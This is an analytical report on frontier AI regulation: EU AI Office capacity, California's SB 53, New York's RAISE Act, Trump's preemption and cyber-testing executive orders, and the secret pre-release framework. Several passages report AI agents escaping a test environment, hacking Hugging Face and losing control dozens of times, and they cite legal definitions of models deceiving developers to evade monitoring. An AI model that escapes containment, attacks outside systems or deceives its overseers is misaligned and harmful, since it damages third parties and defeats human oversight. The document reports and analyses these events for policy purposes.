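The Act's concepts are harder to update than its numerical thresholds. The Act applies mainly to models on the market, which made sense when the danger seemed to come from customers misusing a product. In the summer of 2026, models did damage while their developers were still testing them, and the Act's research exemption became the main legal obstacle to responding. A delegated act on thresholds cannot change that exemption, so the EU will need to amend the Act again if the companies' lawyers are right about the exemption's scope.

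### Whether the Office has enough technical staff

The EU AI Office's unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Agence Europe counted 40 people working on AI safety out of 140 in the whole Office. Britain's institute, which has no rules to enforce, has over 100 technical staff. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, found the Office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for general-purpose models by 2030.

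The EU was expanding the Office by the end of July, Fortune (2026) reported, and has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser. The Scientific Panel adds outside expertise, and the Office can hire independent experts for an evaluation. The Act also leaves most of the work to the companies, which have to run and document the tests, so the Office needs only enough staff to check that work, not to repeat it all.

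The AI Office's shortage of specialists does the most harm when it has to check companies' claims. In an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises, Pour Demain, two other groups and researchers including Stuart Russell warned that the most demanding duties rely on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, adds that companies largely decide for themselves what "safe" means and when they have tested enough, and need not disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible and comparable without dictating them. Hungary has suggested placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories. This would help with verification but require even more of the specialists the Office lacks.

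## State frontier AI laws and the December 2025 order against them

In the United States, states passed the first laws on frontier models. California's governor signed one in September 2025, New York's in December 2025 and Illinois's in July 2026. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so he directed federal officials to pressure the states, mainly through lawsuits and grant conditions.

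### Why Newsom vetoed SB 1047

California's first attempt was SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that the legislature passed in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million worth of computing to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training, build in a way to shut the model down completely and hire independent auditors every year. The bill also banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. If a violation caused harm, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training.

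OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes and then wrote that the benefits of the amended version probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported it. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that eight of California's members of Congress also took the unusual step of intervening on a state bill.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he argued that a small, specialised model could be as dangerous as a large one, so a law limited to the largest models might give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill held large models to the same strict standards whether people used them for critical decisions or basic tasks. But he remained open to state regulation and wrote that California might have to act alone if Congress did not. The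 same day, the California Governor's Office (2024) announced that he had signed a narrower bill telling the state's Office of Emergency Services to study the risks of generative AI to critical infrastructure.

Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose California Report on Frontier AI Policy (by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues) came out in June 2025. They took no position on particular bills, but recommended that developers disclose their safety practices and report harmful incidents, that outsiders assess the models, and that the law protect whistleblowers. They called this approach "trust but verify", because companies would choose their own precautions and others would check them.

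### What SB 53 requires of developers

Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, exactly a year after vetoing the first, SB 1047. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and made California the first state to regulate frontier developers directly, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 training operations, although Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for concentrating on large models. A poorly chosen threshold does less damage in SB 53, because a company above the threshold must publish documents but does not have to hold back a product. The state's Department of Technology must also recommend updates to the law every year (California Governor's Office, 2025).

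The heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it uses, how it protects the model's weights and how it manages risks from using the model internally. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

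With each new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of any role outside evaluators played. Every three months, it must send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from its internal use of models. Any frontier developer, large or not, has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the office. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the appropriate authority.

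SB 53 sets civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for them. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3%. SB 53 does not let the state block a release.

A large developer that violates its own published framework also breaks the law, which gives legal force to promises that companies had made voluntarily in Seoul and at the White House. But the company still writes the framework, so it can reduce its legal risk by promising less. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which lets others criticize a weakened promise but doesn't stop the company from weakening it.

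SB 53 protects employees who report a serious danger if their job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed which employees qualify. An engineer who finds a danger by accident may therefore have less protection than a colleague on the safety team.

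The legislature also prepared for federal rules. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are at least as strict as California's. A developer that chooses to follow the designated document satisfies the state's reporting duty, but if it breaks the federal terms, it also breaks state law. Federal guidance that isn't binding by itself could become enforceable this way. The provision covers only incident reports, so the developer would still have to publish a framework.

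### New York's version

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The original bill banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it on December 19, 2025. The final text replaced much of the bill with California's wording, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

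The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* contains the amended text. In it, legislators explain that safety frameworks had become an industry practice but that some developers disclosed too little or did so inconsistently.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Model threshold | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | Same |
| Large developer | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same |
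| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Time if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Acceptance of equivalent federal reporting rules | Yes | Yes |
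| Registration | None | A disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years |

New York's 72-hour deadline starts when the developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer cannot delay it by prolonging its own investigation. Large developers pay for the new office in proportional shares. They may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and the office does not have to approve the model, so the requirement is closer to registration than to a licence.

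Legislators in both states passed a ban on dangerous releases, but neither state ended up with one. Illinois then went further than either on verification. On July 6, 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed a law requiring AI developers to hire an independent auditor to check their safety practices, which no other US jurisdiction requires, according to *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026).

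### What the December order told agencies to do

The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or Executive Order 14365, followed failed attempts in Congress to preempt state AI laws. In it, Trump complained that fifty sets of rules would burden start-ups, that some states made companies build "ideological bias" into models, and that some laws reached beyond state borders. The only law he named was Colorado's, which deals with discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring. But the order's criteria also cover laws that may compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, which could include SB 53. SB 53 had immediately become a top target in Washington, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*.

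An executive order alone cannot override state law, because the US Constitution gives that force only to itself, federal statutes and treaties. Congress has not given the president a general power to cancel state AI laws either, so Trump's order assigned other work to federal agencies:

| Tool | Deadline | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force | 30 days | Ask courts to strike down state laws | A judge has to find the state law unlawful |
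| Commerce Department list of "onerous" laws | 90 days | Pick out laws for lawsuits and funding conditions | A law on the list stays in force |
| Conditions on broadband money | 90 days | Deny listed states funds not meant for building networks | The statute that created the programme |
| Conditions on other grants | None | Make a state promise not to enforce its law while it receives a grant | The agency needs authority to add the condition, and the state can refuse the money |
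| Federal Communications Commission proceeding | 90 days after the list | Consider a federal disclosure standard that preempts state ones | The commission needs power from Congress over AI developers |
| Federal Trade Commission policy statement | 90 days | Argue that some state laws force AI models to deceive people | A policy statement does not bind courts |

Trump told the advisers drafting a federal preemption statute to exempt state laws on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI. Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, point out that these exemptions apply only to the draft statute, so the task force could still sue over a child safety law.

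### How strong the legal tools are

The task force could argue that state AI laws burden trade between states. Courts read the Constitution's Commerce Clause as limiting such burdens even where Congress has passed no law. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, makes this case against proposals in California and New York, arguing that they impose costs far beyond the two states that outweigh the local benefits. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law banning the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. A California company that publishes one safety framework for the whole country has a weaker complaint than those farmers, who had to rebuild their barns.

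The First Amendment is a more serious threat to SB 53. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated it by making social media companies report how they defined and moderated content such as hate speech. The federal government could argue that requiring a safety framework also forces a company to state opinions on a disputed subject. California could answer that test results and incident reports are facts about a product, which governments have more freedom to make companies disclose. That argument is stronger for incident reports than for a company's explanation of which risks it considers catastrophic.

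The Federal Trade Commission's argument concerns states that make developers change a model's truthful output, so it does not apply to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which regulate what companies publish about their models. A federal disclosure standard from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would conflict directly with both laws. But the FCC regulates communications networks and has no clear mandate over how AI developers manage catastrophic risk, and courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of its own powers.

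Funding conditions can work without a court ruling, because a state that needs the money may decide not to enforce its law. The broadband programme was worth $42.5 billion, but the order reaches only the part not meant for building networks. The Supreme Court requires Congress to make grant conditions clear and relate them to the purpose of the money. Rural internet access has little to do with whether OpenAI publishes a safety framework; the order's stated link is that conflicting AI laws undermine the networks. Klapper and colleagues also expected states to object that Washington was commandeering them, which the Constitution forbids. A condition is easier to defend than a direct command if the state can realistically refuse it.

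### How the states responded

The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026. In April it joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's discrimination law. Colorado's law regulates certain uses of AI, so the case does not test the frontier laws in California and New York, which regulate the developers of the largest models. Commerce's list was due by March 11, 2026.

Officials from both parties opposed federal preemption. Klapper and colleagues report that governors and attorneys general, including several prominent Republicans, objected before Trump signed the order, especially over child safety and copyright. Newsom responded the day Trump signed it with a statement titled *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (California Governor's Office, 2025). In March 2026 he signed his own order on AI protections, which the California Governor's Office contrasted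 with Trump's policy in *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026).

The order did not stop states from legislating. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after it, Illinois passed its audit law the following summer, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. SB 53 was still in force in November 2026. Federal pressure may have affected what the laws contain, though. Hochul cut the RAISE Act to nearly match California's text in the same month as Trump's order, but she had other reasons, including industry lobbying and the benefit to companies of similar rules in both states.

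### Enforcement in SB 53's first year

The first public accusation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that the company's framework therefore required safeguards that OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods (Fortune, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim*, 2026). The dispute shows that compliance with SB 53 can depend on the wording of a framework that the company wrote itself.

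In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Pho reports that, according to the state, the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a mandatory report. The reason is the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which New York copied. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which for property means over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring can also qualify, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

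The EU's rules led to a report and California's did not, because the EU's cover serious cybersecurity breaches that injure nobody. Unlike the AI Act, California's definition has no general exemption for research and testing, so legislators could close the gap by lowering the level of harm required. New York's law will have the same gap when it takes effect, and its shorter deadline will not help if a company has no duty to report.

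Wiener told Pho's newspaper, Mission Local, that Newsom should have signed SB 1047. That bill might have given the state a better claim because, in addition to disclosure, it required safety precautions before training. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

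*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced that Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. On November 16 he sued the company in a state court in San Francisco. In *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, Barmann (2026) describes claims of public nuisance, which means harming a right the whole community shares, and of violating California's Unfair Competition Law. Barmann mentions no claim under SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and he wants damages and a court order to end the practices.

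The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). OpenAI replied that Bonta had singled it out for a problem every major laboratory had found, and that it would keep cooperating with his office. No court has ruled on the allegations.

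California thus had a frontier AI statute but brought its biggest case under general laws not written for AI. Other states have used general laws without having a frontier law. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's safety in June 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, a coalition of 15 states demanded information from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). A federal statute that displaced only laws about AI would therefore leave officials of both parties some ways to sue, including the Republican attorneys general of Florida and Pennsylvania.

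### One national standard or several state laws

Supporters of a single standard argue that the AI market is national and that Congress should set its rules. Frazier and Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, object that legislators in California, Colorado, Illinois and New York want to impose their will on the rest of the country. This is a serious democratic objection because a developer is unlikely to train a separate model for Texas, and Texans may therefore live with safety rules made by people they cannot vote out.

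The complaint about burdens on start-ups is much weaker against these laws, because most of the duties don't apply to companies with revenue of $500 million or less. The complaint about a patchwork is only partly right. CSIS sees a consensus emerging around published safety frameworks, and New York copied its definitions from California, but companies still face two reporting deadlines and, in Illinois, an audit.

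Defenders of the state laws point out that Congress has not passed a frontier law, so preemption alone would remove binding rules without replacing them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a conservative think tank, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Defenders also see the states as a source of evidence, and Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that California's experience can inform federal policy. California has to learn what goes wrong for this to work, but SB 53 did not require a report on the Hugging Face attack.

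Companies have disagreed about state AI laws, and OpenAI has changed its position. OpenAI and Google asked the White House in March 2025 for a federal framework to replace state rules on frontier models, and Andreessen Horowitz argued for one that September. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, though it also preferred a federal standard. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026, weeks after its models hacked Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). According to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026), the company wanted amendments to "expand safeguards". By November, OpenAI and Anthropic supported a comprehensive bill in Congress.

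## The June 2026 order and the unpublished testing framework

While the Trump administration was trying to stop states from regulating frontier developers, it began to review new models itself. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, invites developers to give the government early access to models that are unusually good at hacking. The Federal Register published the order's full text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), but the administration has refused to publish the framework that puts it into practice.

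### Claude Mythos Preview and the abandoned May draft

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public because it considered the model's hacking ability too dangerous. It gave selected organisations access so they could secure their own software. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at turning software flaws into working attacks, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

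*Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, from the newsletter binarybreakaway (2026), traces the order to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview. The Miami Herald reported in May that the White House was grappling with the model's implications. Anthropic alone had decided which organisations could use the model for their defence, and the order later gave the government a role in such decisions.

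Some groups wanted a tougher response. In May, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urged officials to screen large developers' models for cyberattack and weapons capabilities, and to refuse government contracts to companies whose models failed. The order contains no such condition. The proposal had a better chance in court than a general licensing requirement, because the government has more freedom to choose its suppliers than to license products.

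The administration planned a signing ceremony with technology executives for May 21, but Trump called it off that day. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the leaked draft in full and cited Politico's account that David Sacks, the administration's AI czar, had taken industry's concerns to Trump the night before. Sacks argued that companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow innovation and help China, and that a voluntary framework might one day become mandatory. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead.

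Politico also reported a simpler explanation, that leading chief executives could not attend and would have sent more junior staff. Trump also faced pressure to sign the order. Steve Bannon, a longtime ally, and more than 60 other conservative leaders had written to him, urging him to do so and calling for more oversight of "potentially dangerous" models.

### From 90 days to 30

Less than two weeks later, Trump signed a nearly identical text. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a comparison by the lobbying firm BGR, finds two notable changes. The signed order cut the maximum period of government access from 90 days to 30, though some industry officials had wanted 14. It also added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the framework's drafters had to consult. The May draft had named only the director of NIST, who works for the Secretary.

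The draft already contained the same sentence ruling out a licensing requirement, so the order Trump signed added no new safeguard against the danger Sacks had raised, that a voluntary review would become mandatory. The main gain for developers was a shorter review.

The difference is easiest to see for a developer that plans to give a model to its first outside partners on September 1:

| Version | Longest period of government access | Earliest date the government gets the model |
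|---|---|---|
| May draft | 90 days | June 3 |
| Signed order | 30 days | August 2 |
| Some industry officials' preference | 14 days | August 18 |

The length of the review matters because leading developers release new models every few weeks or months, as Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), from a lawsuit over the framework, points out. If a developer released a model every two months, a 90-day review would have left it with two models under review about half the time. A model may also change a good deal in the three months before release, so early test results might not apply to the version customers use.

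Thirty days is enough time to test a model. The British and American institutes published their joint results on Kimi K3 a week after its release. But 30 days is a short time for a power company to fix the flaws a new model finds in the company's software. The order leaves most of that work to the next stage, when selected partners get the model.

### How section 3 works

Section 3 gave officials 60 days, until August 1, to create a test and a framework. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency shared the lead. The NSA is the Defense Department agency that intercepts communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks.

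The test is a classified "benchmarking process" that measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities. Officials then choose a threshold, and a model above it counts as a covered frontier model. Biden's order had used a public threshold of 10^26 training operations, so a company could calculate for itself whether its model exceeded it. A threshold based on hacking ability reflects the danger more closely, because it can include a small model that is very good at attacks and exclude a large one that is not. But a developer cannot work out alone whether its model is covered, and officials share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

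The threshold also depends only on a model's hacking ability, so a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order. Biden's order and the EU's Code of Practice both cover biological risks as well as cyberattacks.

The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the cybersecurity agency and other defence officials. The order's grammar leaves it unclear whether the director only sets the threshold or also rules on each model. The Commerce Department, whose institute had tested frontier models since 2024, advises on the design of the whole scheme, but the director need not consult it about the determination.

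The framework then lets a developer ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer can also work with officials to select those partners, who get the model early to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Officials must protect the developer's secrets throughout, with rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and the risk that an insider leaks the model.

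The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to partners, which comes before the general release, though many summaries describe this as access 30 days before the model's release. In the example above, the government could have the model from August 2 and the partners from September 1, with the public launch later. The 30 days are a maximum with no minimum, so a developer that offered two days would still be within the order's terms.

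Section 2 shows what the partners are for. It tells officials to help defenders such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. It also created a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. The White House launched it on July 14 as GOLD EAGLE. The aim is for defenders to use a new model to find and repair weaknesses before criminals can exploit them with an equally capable one.

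According to Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, the clearinghouse relies on a 2015 statute that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. Those protections expire unless Congress renews them, and they lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025. A senior official said at the launch that the clearinghouse would be "fundamentally challenged" without renewal. An executive order could create the clearinghouse quickly, but it can't extend the liability protections.

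### What the order leaves undefined

The order does not define "trusted partner", so the term could cover a bank, a rival developer or an allied government. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers. This fits a sequence in which the US government always goes first, but neither government has confirmed that the request was based on the framework.

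The order also does not set how long the partner stage should last or when general release may follow. On paper, the developer decides. It could release the model to the public a day after giving it to partners, though this would leave hospitals and utilities almost no time to use it. The developer and officials must "collaborate" to select the partners, but the order has no rule for what happens if they disagree.

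The largest gap is that section 3 does not require the developer to fix a danger that officials find in testing, or give officials any power to delay the launch. A developer that thinks the NSA has wrongly classified its model also has no right of appeal, because section 5 states that the order creates no legally enforceable rights. These omissions make sense for a voluntary arrangement, since a company that objects can withdraw, but they become a problem if withdrawing would harm it.

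### The clause against licensing

Section 3(c) states that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause stops officials from citing section 3 as authority for a licence, but it does not restrict the powers that agencies already hold under other laws, all of which section 5 preserves. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

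Even without the clause in section 3(c), the order very probably could not have created a licence. Trump cited "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" as his authority and named no particular statute. Mark and Scher had concluded in 2025 that no agency could restrict frontier releases in general without new authority from Congress, and the *Youngstown* case makes it hard for a president to impose such restrictions without Congress.

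But the claim that no mandatory scheme would have been lawful goes too far. Biden's reporting duty was mandatory, and the Defense Production Act gave it a reasonable legal basis. Trump could probably have required developers to report their own results on hacking tests in the same way. The legal objection is much stronger against a rule that makes companies wait for permission.

Government lawyers also discussed these limits. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes a draft order dated May 24, three days after the cancelled signing, in which the National Cyber Director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel discuss legal authority. The administration has refused to release the draft.

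The clause also makes the order harder to challenge in court, because an invitation to volunteer causes no legal injury. Lawyers still doubted that companies would feel free to refuse. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form" but stresses how much machinery it creates. A legal commentary on Mondaq suggests that joining may be close to mandatory in practice, because companies that stay out risk national security scrutiny and reputational damage.

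### What is known of the August framework

The administration finished the framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google reviewed a draft and sent edits in late July, Fortune (2026) reported, citing Politico. On August 3 a White House official announced that the framework was complete and that talks with "many more" companies were under way, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went through the text with invited companies the next day.

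The White House has not published a list of participants. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies taking part. Taking part in the talks does not commit a company to submit any particular model.

People briefed on the meetings described some of the contents to reporters, and Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives the fullest account:

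- The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, without clearly defining either condition.
- It excludes open models, which anyone can download, and states that nothing in it restricts such models after their release.
- During the 30-day review it limits employees' access to the model, which has to stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it.
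- Officials from several parts of the administration share the review.

Officials also encouraged companies to send versions close to the ones they planned to release. This makes the results more relevant to the final product, but it leaves less time to change the model if the tests go badly.

The order refers only to cyber capabilities, whereas the framework's leaked definition refers to national security risks in general, which could include weapons. The leaked definition also distinguishes between open and closed models, which the order does not. The classified threshold may supply the missing detail, but a company outside the talks cannot check whether it does.

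Excluding open models is the most questionable choice in the leaked account. Testing before release is most useful when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards. The exclusion also means that a closed model may wait up to 30 days, plus the partner stage, while an equally capable open one faces no review. However, Chinese developers publish many of the best open models and would be unlikely to submit them to the NSA. Reviewing only American open models would then slow American developers without keeping the capability from attackers for long. This argument is weaker if an American open model is ahead of its Chinese rivals, and officials could have limited the review to such cases.

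The most revealing details about trusted partners come from the government's list of documents it refused to release. Bot Mutiny counts 28 records on the list, nearly all emails, that told AI labs which partners officials had cleared to use a covered model before its release. The government said the names came from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes. This suggests that developers propose their own customers and officials decide which of them get early access.

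The earliest of these records dates from June 25, five weeks before the framework was complete, when the government was already clearing partners under unfinished terms. On June 26, according to a letter from five senators, Anthropic restored access to one of its restricted models for a set of trusted partners, and OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration.

### The fight over publication

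Observers had expected to see the framework, because the order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. The White House official who announced its completion told Axios that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The White House did not answer when Semafor asked why it was withholding the framework (*White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, 2026). People familiar with the August 4 meeting told Semafor that officials planned a public event later that month to promote the framework.

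Democratic Senators Gillibrand, Schiff, Warner, Coons and Kelly wrote to six senior officials on August 3. Their letter, published by the U.S. Senate (2026), contains nine questions, including which standards and legal authorities the administration uses, which officials decide, how a company can contest a decision, and whether outside experts can take part in the benchmarking. The senators asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, and argued that a rigorous and predictable review ultimately needs a statute.

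They mainly argued that unpredictable rules push customers towards Chinese models. They pointed out that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the government forced Anthropic to suspend two models in June. That is weak evidence against the framework's secrecy, because the shutdown happened before the framework existed and investors may not have been reacting to government policy at all. The argument about planning is more convincing. A hospital or bank deciding whether to build on an American model needs to know what could interrupt its access, and published procedures would help it judge that risk.

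On August 7, Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. It sued four agencies on September 1. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns* (2026). The government soon handed over 132 pages of records, but Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly".

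In mid-September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, the identities of the trusted partners, the legal authority for the programmes and the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. On October 30 the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. The framework takes up seven of those pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides reached in September.

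The government cited three grounds for withholding the framework: national security, the 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information, and the protection for internal deliberations, presidential communications and legal advice. The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Officials may have classified the text later, or it may contain some classified passages. A few such passages would not justify withholding all seven pages, though the government says it cannot separate out any part for release. The protection for deliberations is also doubtful for a finished policy, because the Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975) that it generally does not cover rules an agency has already adopted.

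On October 6, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators were asking about the industry's influence on the text. By early December, there was no sign that a court had ruled on the exemptions or that the administration had published the framework.

### Which parts need to be secret

The case for secrecy is different for each part of the scheme:

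| Part | Reason to keep it secret | Reason to publish it |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks | Attackers could learn from them, and developers could train models to pass | Outside researchers could check that the tests work |
| Threshold | It shows which abilities most worry the NSA, and a developer could aim just below it | Developers could plan ahead |
| Names of trusted partners | Thieves would know who holds an unreleased hacking tool, and customer lists are commercial secrets | Competitors and the public could spot favouritism |
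| Criteria for choosing partners | Weak | Excluded companies could learn how to qualify |
| Procedure, deadlines and responsible officials | Weak | Companies could decide whether to join, and Congress could oversee the scheme |

Classification is easiest to defend for the test tasks, but even there it prevents anyone outside the government from finding mistakes in the tests. Officials could reduce this problem by letting cleared outside experts examine them, as the senators seem to suggest in their question about independent experts.

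Critics have mostly accepted some secrecy. Protect Democracy did not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the progressive Public Citizen, asked Trump to publish the framework. They accepted that he might have good reasons to withhold parts of it, but they wanted to see its standards, structure and operating details.

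A government can publish its rules without publishing the reports companies submit under them. The EU publishes its Code of Practice, while companies send their full risk reports to the AI Office. Biden's order similarly made its thresholds public and kept company reports confidential. In both cases, companies could read the rules before they had to follow them, and outsiders could debate their merits.

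Secrecy also affects competition. Semafor reported industry concerns that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer because they knew too little about the review. The 28 groups warned that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench them. Companies with less capable models may have little to submit today, but they need to know what will happen when they catch up. Early access to a strong model can also give a customer an advantage by letting it repair its software weeks before a rival. A Cato Institute (2026) commentary from August criticised the administration for hiding the evaluation criteria and the identities of the partners given early access.

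The administration's record makes the risk of favouritism harder to dismiss. Writing for Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the public should not assume the administration is acting in good faith, since it had already retaliated against AI companies that set limits on the use of their technology. There is no public evidence that officials have chosen partners for political reasons, but such evidence would be hard to find while both the names and the criteria are secret. Publishing only the criteria would help without exposing any customer to thieves.

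Protect Democracy's argument about safety research is also strong. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July, the company and two independent research groups published detailed accounts within about six weeks, which other developers could learn from. Nobody outside the framework can tell whether the government tests for the same kind of failure, so a developer may duplicate the government's tests or wrongly assume that officials have covered a risk.

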